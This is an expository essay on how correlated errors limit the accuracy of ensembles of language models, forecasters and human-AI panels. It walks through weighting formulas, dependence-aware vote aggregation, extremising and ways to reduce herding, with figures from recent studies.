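Suppose two AI systems each have an error variance of 1, and their errors have a covariance of 0.8. Their average has a variance of 0.90. A third system like them lowers this to 0.87, and an endless supply would lower it only to 0.80. Now suppose the third member is instead an outsider with a larger variance, 1.5, but a covariance of only 0.2 with each system. The plain average of the three then has a variance of

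(1 + 1 + 1.5 + 2 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2)/9 = 0.66

Adding the outsider improves the panel far more than adding another good member would, even though the outsider is the least accurate. The best weighting also gives the outsider the most weight, 0.35 compared with 0.325 for each AI system.

Weights can reduce an error that some members share, but not one that all of them share. Adding the same independent error, with variance k, to every member's judgement raises all the variances and covariances by k. The weights stay the same, because k cancels in the formula, and the combined variance rises by k.

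Finding the weights requires questions with known answers. The formula's denominator is the variance of the difference between the two forecasts, which can be calculated from the forecasts alone, but the numerator depends on their errors. If the AI systems forecast 80 and the outsider forecasts 50, the gap does not show which is wrong. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) proves that when all members are equally accurate on average, the best weights maximise the disagreement in the weighted panel. Disagreement can be measured without known answers, but equal accuracy then has to be assumed.

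### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In the example, the best weights give a variance of 0.655 and equal weights give 0.656. Forecasters often find that weights that should be optimal do worse than a plain average, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports Smith and Wallis's 2009 explanation that when the best weights are nearly equal, the noise from estimating them outweighs the gain from using them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) adds that the estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are.

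For n members with normally distributed errors, estimating the weights from N questions raises the variance by roughly (n − 1)/N of its minimum. In the example, someone would need about 2,400 questions with known answers before estimated weights could be expected to be more accurate than equal ones.

Strong correlation makes the estimates especially unstable. If two members have variances of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.9, the less accurate one should get a weight of 14 per cent, but if the covariance is 1.1, it should get −33 per cent. With a small sample, it is easy to mistake one case for the other.

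Learned weights are more useful when members differ a lot. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether 1,121 pairs of language-model forecasters could match the best forecaster in their group, which was not in the pair. Learned combinations did so in 28.1 per cent of pairs and plain averages in 6.2 per cent. Combining more than two forecasters did not consistently help.

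The learned coefficients did not have to add up to 1, so part of the gain may come from scaling down forecasts that were too high overall. Peng and colleagues say that recalibrating individual forecasters does not generally explain the gain. They also split sub-questions at random between training and test sets, so parts of the same question could appear in both sets, which would favour the learned rule.

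### Judges who repeat one another

Votes have a similar formula if members err independently. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, show that on questions with K options, a member who is right with probability x should get the weight

log[(K − 1)x / (1 − x)]

With two options, accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7 give weights of about 2.2, 0.85 and 0.85. The first member outweighs the other two together, so the weighted panel is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a plain majority.

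These weights are inaccurate when judges repeat one another. Suppose judges A and B are each right 70 per cent of the time and always vote alike, while C is right 80 per cent of the time, independently of them. A and B vote yes and C votes no. If yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the formula for independent judges gives yes a probability of 58 per cent. But B's vote adds no information to A's, so the correct probability is 37 per cent.

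Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, correct for this with a model that physicists developed for magnets. Write J_j = 1 if judge j votes yes and 0 otherwise. The probability of a set of votes is proportional to

exp(sum of h_j J_j over judges + sum of W_jk J_j J_k over pairs)

Here h_j measures how readily judge j votes yes, and W_jk measures how strongly judges j and k vote yes together. The model has one set of h values for items whose correct answer is yes and another for items whose correct answer is no. The W values may or may not differ between the two.

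The method needs no answer key. The program starts with a guess at the probability that each item's correct answer is yes, and fits the h and W values to those guesses. It then uses the fitted values to recalculate the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the probabilities settle. The researchers tested the method with six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

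| Task | Plain majority | Weighted majority | Same W for both answers | Separate W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? | 80 | 82 | 88 | 90 |
| Is a comment toxic? | 69 | 72 | 77 | 79 |
| Is a summary accurate? | 60 | 61 | 64 | 68 |

Gains of 8 to 10 points over a plain majority vote are large for a method that only recombines the same votes. But the table compares only ways of combining votes, and omits the best single judge, which often beats a vote. The most flexible version has 42 h and W values for six judges, so it needs many items, and Balasubramanian and colleagues have not proved that the fitting procedure finds the correct values.

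Modelling the dependence between judges reduces the damage from errors that some of them share, because it avoids counting the same mistake several times. It can't correct a misconception that all the judges hold. Without an answer key, the program searches for a hidden yes-or-no answer that explains the pattern of votes, and a universal misconception explains that pattern as well as the truth does.

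Developers can also choose models for the group by considering how much their errors depend on one another. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) does this with hidden error scores that are correlated between models, but estimating those correlations again requires questions with known answers.

### The surprisingly popular answer

In 2017 Dražen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that can overturn a mistaken majority. Each person gives an answer and also predicts how others will answer. The rule chooses the answer that is more popular than people predicted.

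Suppose 65 per cent of a group believe that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and they expect 90 per cent of people to agree. The other 35 per cent know that it is Harrisburg, but expect 75 per cent of people to say Philadelphia. The average prediction for Philadelphia is 85 per cent. Its actual share is only 65 per cent, so the rule picks Harrisburg. The rule reduces shared error here because the people who know the right answer also know that the mistake is common.

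Ai and colleagues adapted the rule to language models without asking for predictions. They used past questions to measure how often a model gives each answer, given another model's answer, and used these frequencies to predict each model's vote from the others' votes. This doesn't require an answer key. The adapted rule picks the answer whose actual votes most exceed its predicted votes.

If models err independently, this rule is worse than a majority vote. Suppose that, of four models choosing between two options, two are always right and two guess. On one question, the accurate models choose the first option and the guessers both choose the second, so a majority vote is tied. Given the others' votes, the frequencies predict 2.33 votes for the first option, because the two accurate models always agree. It gets only two, so the rule discounts the accurate models' predictable agreement and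 picks the wrong option.

The researchers therefore inverted the rule. It now subtracts the number of votes one would predict if each of the other models had given a different answer. In the example, the prediction for the first option drops to 1.67, which is less than the two votes it received, so it wins. In a simulation of four independent models with accuracies from 0.6 to 0.9, the original rule was right on 79.9 per cent of two-option questions, a majority vote on 85.1 per cent and the inverse rule on 90.5 per cent.

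The independence assumption hides a weakness of the inverse rule, which rewards models for agreeing predictably whether they are accurate or share a mistake. The rule may therefore amplify shared error that a statistical model of their dependence would discount.

The gains on real questions were smaller. With four fairly strong models, the inverse rule beat the vote by 1.1 points on choosing the better of two responses, 0.7 on the general-knowledge test MMLU and 0.5 on predicting which women would drop out of a maternal health programme. A second method provisionally treated the inverse rule's answers as correct to estimate each model's accuracy, then weighted the votes by the formula above. It beat the vote by 1.5, 1.1 and 0.5 points. On MMLU, the best single model still did better than any of these rules. Adding four weaker models lowered the best result on all three tasks.

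On MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong option, the vote was right 17.2 per cent of the time, the inverse rule 18.7 per cent and the weighted vote 24.8 per cent. The weighted vote did best, but it still got about three quarters of these questions wrong.

### Pushing averages away from one half

An average of probabilities can be too cautious. If three forecasters start from even odds and each has separate evidence that justifies a probability of 0.7, their combined evidence justifies 0.93, but their average is 0.7. Extremising corrects this by multiplying the average log-odds by a factor d greater than 1:

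log[p̂ / (1 − p̂)] = d × average of log[p_i / (1 − p_i)]

The right factor for multiplying the average log odds depends on how much information the members share. It is n if n members start from even odds and have fully separate evidence, and 1 if they all have the same evidence and read it correctly. A common compromise is √3, about 1.73, which turns 0.7 into 0.81. In the example with separate evidence, using √3 improves the expected Brier score from 0.119 to 0.081. If the three members had instead all read one article that justifies 0.7, using √3 would worsen the score from 0.210 to 0.223.

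*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that averages ten runs of a forecaster with web search. Multiplying the log-odds of that average by √3 improved its Brier score on ForecastBench from 0.1140 to 0.1076. The ten runs used the same model and could search the same web, so separate evidence probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. More likely, the model's forecasts tended to be too cautious, and the correction reduced this shared error.

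The same correction has also failed. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) applied it to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1, and the Brier score got 1.7 per cent worse. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used the opposite correction, moving averages above 0.30 halfway back towards 0.30 and those below it a fifth of the way. This improved the score from 0.221 to 0.201 on a dataset not used to choose the settings. A developer therefore needs resolved questions to find out whether a system is too cautious or too bold.

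Comparing a system's forecasts of related events is another way to detect errors. If a system gives a candidate a 50 per cent chance of winning by at least one point and a 60 per cent chance of winning by at least five, the two forecasts cannot both be right. For each question, Yuan and colleagues generated related questions, had the forecaster answer them all, and trained a second model to reconcile the answers after reading the reasoning behind them. The Brier score improved by 9.3 per cent, compared with 6.6 per cent for averaging ten runs on the original question. When the second model could not read the reasoning, the gain fell to 2.7 per cent. Contradictions can expose errors that repeated runs share, but not when a system's wrong answers are consistent with each other.

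### Different models and mixed crowds

The outsider in the first example suggests looking for members whose errors differ. Choosing models from different developers does not guarantee this. On the nine-judge panel, the errors of judges from different developers were about as correlated as those of judges from the same developer. Among the forecasters that Aitchison and colleagues tested, mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro gained at most about 0.6 points over the better of the two. Adding a model trained specially for forecasting gained about 2.7 points. Both figures are probably too high, because the researchers used the test questions to choose the mixtures.

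Adding human judgements is more promising. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025), Zöller, Berger and colleagues combined physicians' diagnoses with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Each physician or model ranked its diagnoses, and each diagnosis scored 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and so on, multiplied by a weight based on the accuracy of its source. The researchers set the weights using one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest.

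Groups that mixed physicians and models diagnosed more accurately than groups of only physicians or only models. Four of the five models were more accurate than the average physician, but when a model left the correct diagnosis off its list, an individual physician named it in 30 to 38 per cent of cases. Replacing one physician in an all-human group with one of the two best models also made the group more accurate. The models date from 2023 and early 2024, and newer ones may miss fewer of the diagnoses that physicians catch. Diagnosis is also an open-ended task, in which wrong answers tend to differ from one another.

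Mixing can also reduce social bias. Abels and Lenaerts (2025), in *Wisdom from Diversity*, asked language models whether news headlines were genuine. Some headlines had been altered by swapping men and women, young and old, or White and African American people. Plain averages of several models could make the bias worse, because the models leaned the same way. Weights that varied with the topic of the headline reduced bias and improved accuracy, but they had to be learned from headlines already known to be genuine or not. Adding people's judgements helped further.

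Mixed crowds fail to beat their best member when that member is much better than the rest and the others add little. In *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026), 20 language models and a group of people competed in a forecasting tournament on new ventures. The combined forecasts of the best person and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a correlation of 0.67 with the outcomes, lower than Gemini's alone. No larger group beat Gemini either, whether it contained only models, only people or both.

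Combining a system's forecasts with prediction market prices improved accuracy on one set of questions and reduced it on another. On 1,610 questions from active markets, the system in *AIA Forecaster* scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A combination that gave the system a third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either. On 76 easier questions, the system scored 0.075 alone and 0.079 when combined with the price.

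Earlier questions can also help determine when a combination should rely on a model's forecast. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) used a gate fitted to earlier questions to add language models' forecasts to probabilities from outside sources. Over 4,974 questions, the Brier score was 0.0732, compared with 0.0757 for the recalibrated outside probabilities alone. This is an improvement of about 3 per cent, and most of the combination's accuracy came from the outside probabilities.

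### New evidence and separate evidence

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* concludes that reliability has to come from better models or outside sources, not from consensus. For forecasts, the most obvious outside source is recent news. Letting the forecaster in *AIA Forecaster* plan its own searches improved its score on ForecastBench from 0.123 to 0.114. On 64 questions that were still open when it answered, the score was 0.100 with search and 0.361 without. Search removes an error that copies of a model share because their training data contains nothing about later events.

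Finding new facts also helps when runs disagree. The same system has a supervisor, another language model that reads the ten forecasts, searches for facts to settle their disagreements and revises the average only if it is confident. This supervisor scored 0.1125, slightly better than the plain average at 0.1140. A supervisor that only reasoned about the forecasts scored 0.1168, worse than the plain average.

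If all members read the same search results, however, one misleading article can affect every forecast. Li, Tao and colleagues therefore gave three copies of a model partly different documents for each question. All three received the most relevant half, and the rest were divided among them. The copies made forecasts, exchanged their arguments and the documents they had cited, and forecast again. They never saw one another's probabilities.

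On 250 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, dividing the documents among the copies scored 0.1647 before any recalibration (lower is better). An ordinary debate, in which every copy read every document and saw the others' probabilities, scored 0.1815, which is worse than the 0.1782 from giving every question the same probability, the share of questions that resolved yes. In the ordinary debate, disagreement fell by about three quarters after one exchange, and the copies' errors became almost perfectly correlated. The copies converged far less when the documents were divided.

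Dividing the documents may not have been the main cause of the improvement. When every copy read all the documents but the probabilities stayed hidden, the score on the Polymarket questions was 0.1649, practically the same as with divided documents. On a second set of 231 questions, dividing the documents improved the score from 0.243 to 0.221. Hiding the probabilities therefore explains the whole gain on the Polymarket questions and almost none of it on the second set.

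Dividing the evidence among copies of a model turns some shared error into private error, because an article that only one copy has read cannot mislead the others at the start. This division adds no new facts and does not change how the model tends to misread evidence.

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, also tried giving each member different information and found no clear benefit. They used summaries of human forecasters' comments on 202 Metaculus questions. The summaries did not significantly improve the models' forecasts even when a model received all of them, so the members had little useful information to share.

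### First answers before any exchange

Herding is the easiest of these problems to prevent. A program can collect and store every member's answer before any member sees another's. The average of those answers is free of herding, and comparing their errors shows how much error the members shared before contact. The stored answers also serve as a baseline for judging whether the exchange was worthwhile.

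Schneider and Schramm had three models forecast alone, read one another's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. They measured accuracy by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so lower is better. For groups of GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same information, the log loss of the median forecast fell from 0.501 to 0.481. It fell by a similar amount when the models had different information, but the results varied too much to rule out chance. Groups of three copies of one model got slightly worse, though this may also have been chance.

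A second attempt at the question cannot easily explain the gain, because the copies also got a second attempt. But the evidence is weak, because only one of the four tests gave a significant result (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests.

The shared error also depends on what members exchange after their first answers. In the Delphi method, which dates from the 1950s, a panel of human experts answer separately over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers between rounds. The summary usually includes a mean or median, which gives everyone a number to move towards. Exchanging reasons and documents without numbers removes that target, though persuasive but wrong arguments can still spread. This kind of exchange accounted for the whole gain on the Polymarket questions.

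A developer can also limit which members see one another's answers. If nine members are each independently right with probability 0.7, a majority vote on their first answers is right 90 per cent of the time. If they all copy one another until they agree, as in the voter model, the group is right 70 per cent of the time. If they copy only within three separate groups of three, and the groups then vote, the result is right 78 per cent of the time. Separating the groups therefore limits the herding but recovers less than half of the accuracy lost to copying, so members who have no useful information to share should not communicate before the vote.

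When members do have facts to share, a network in which everyone sees the same number of others has no hubs, which would give one member's private error too much weight. Neither separation nor a balanced network changes what the members believed at the start, so if all nine had learned the same false claim, they would repeat it in any arrangement.
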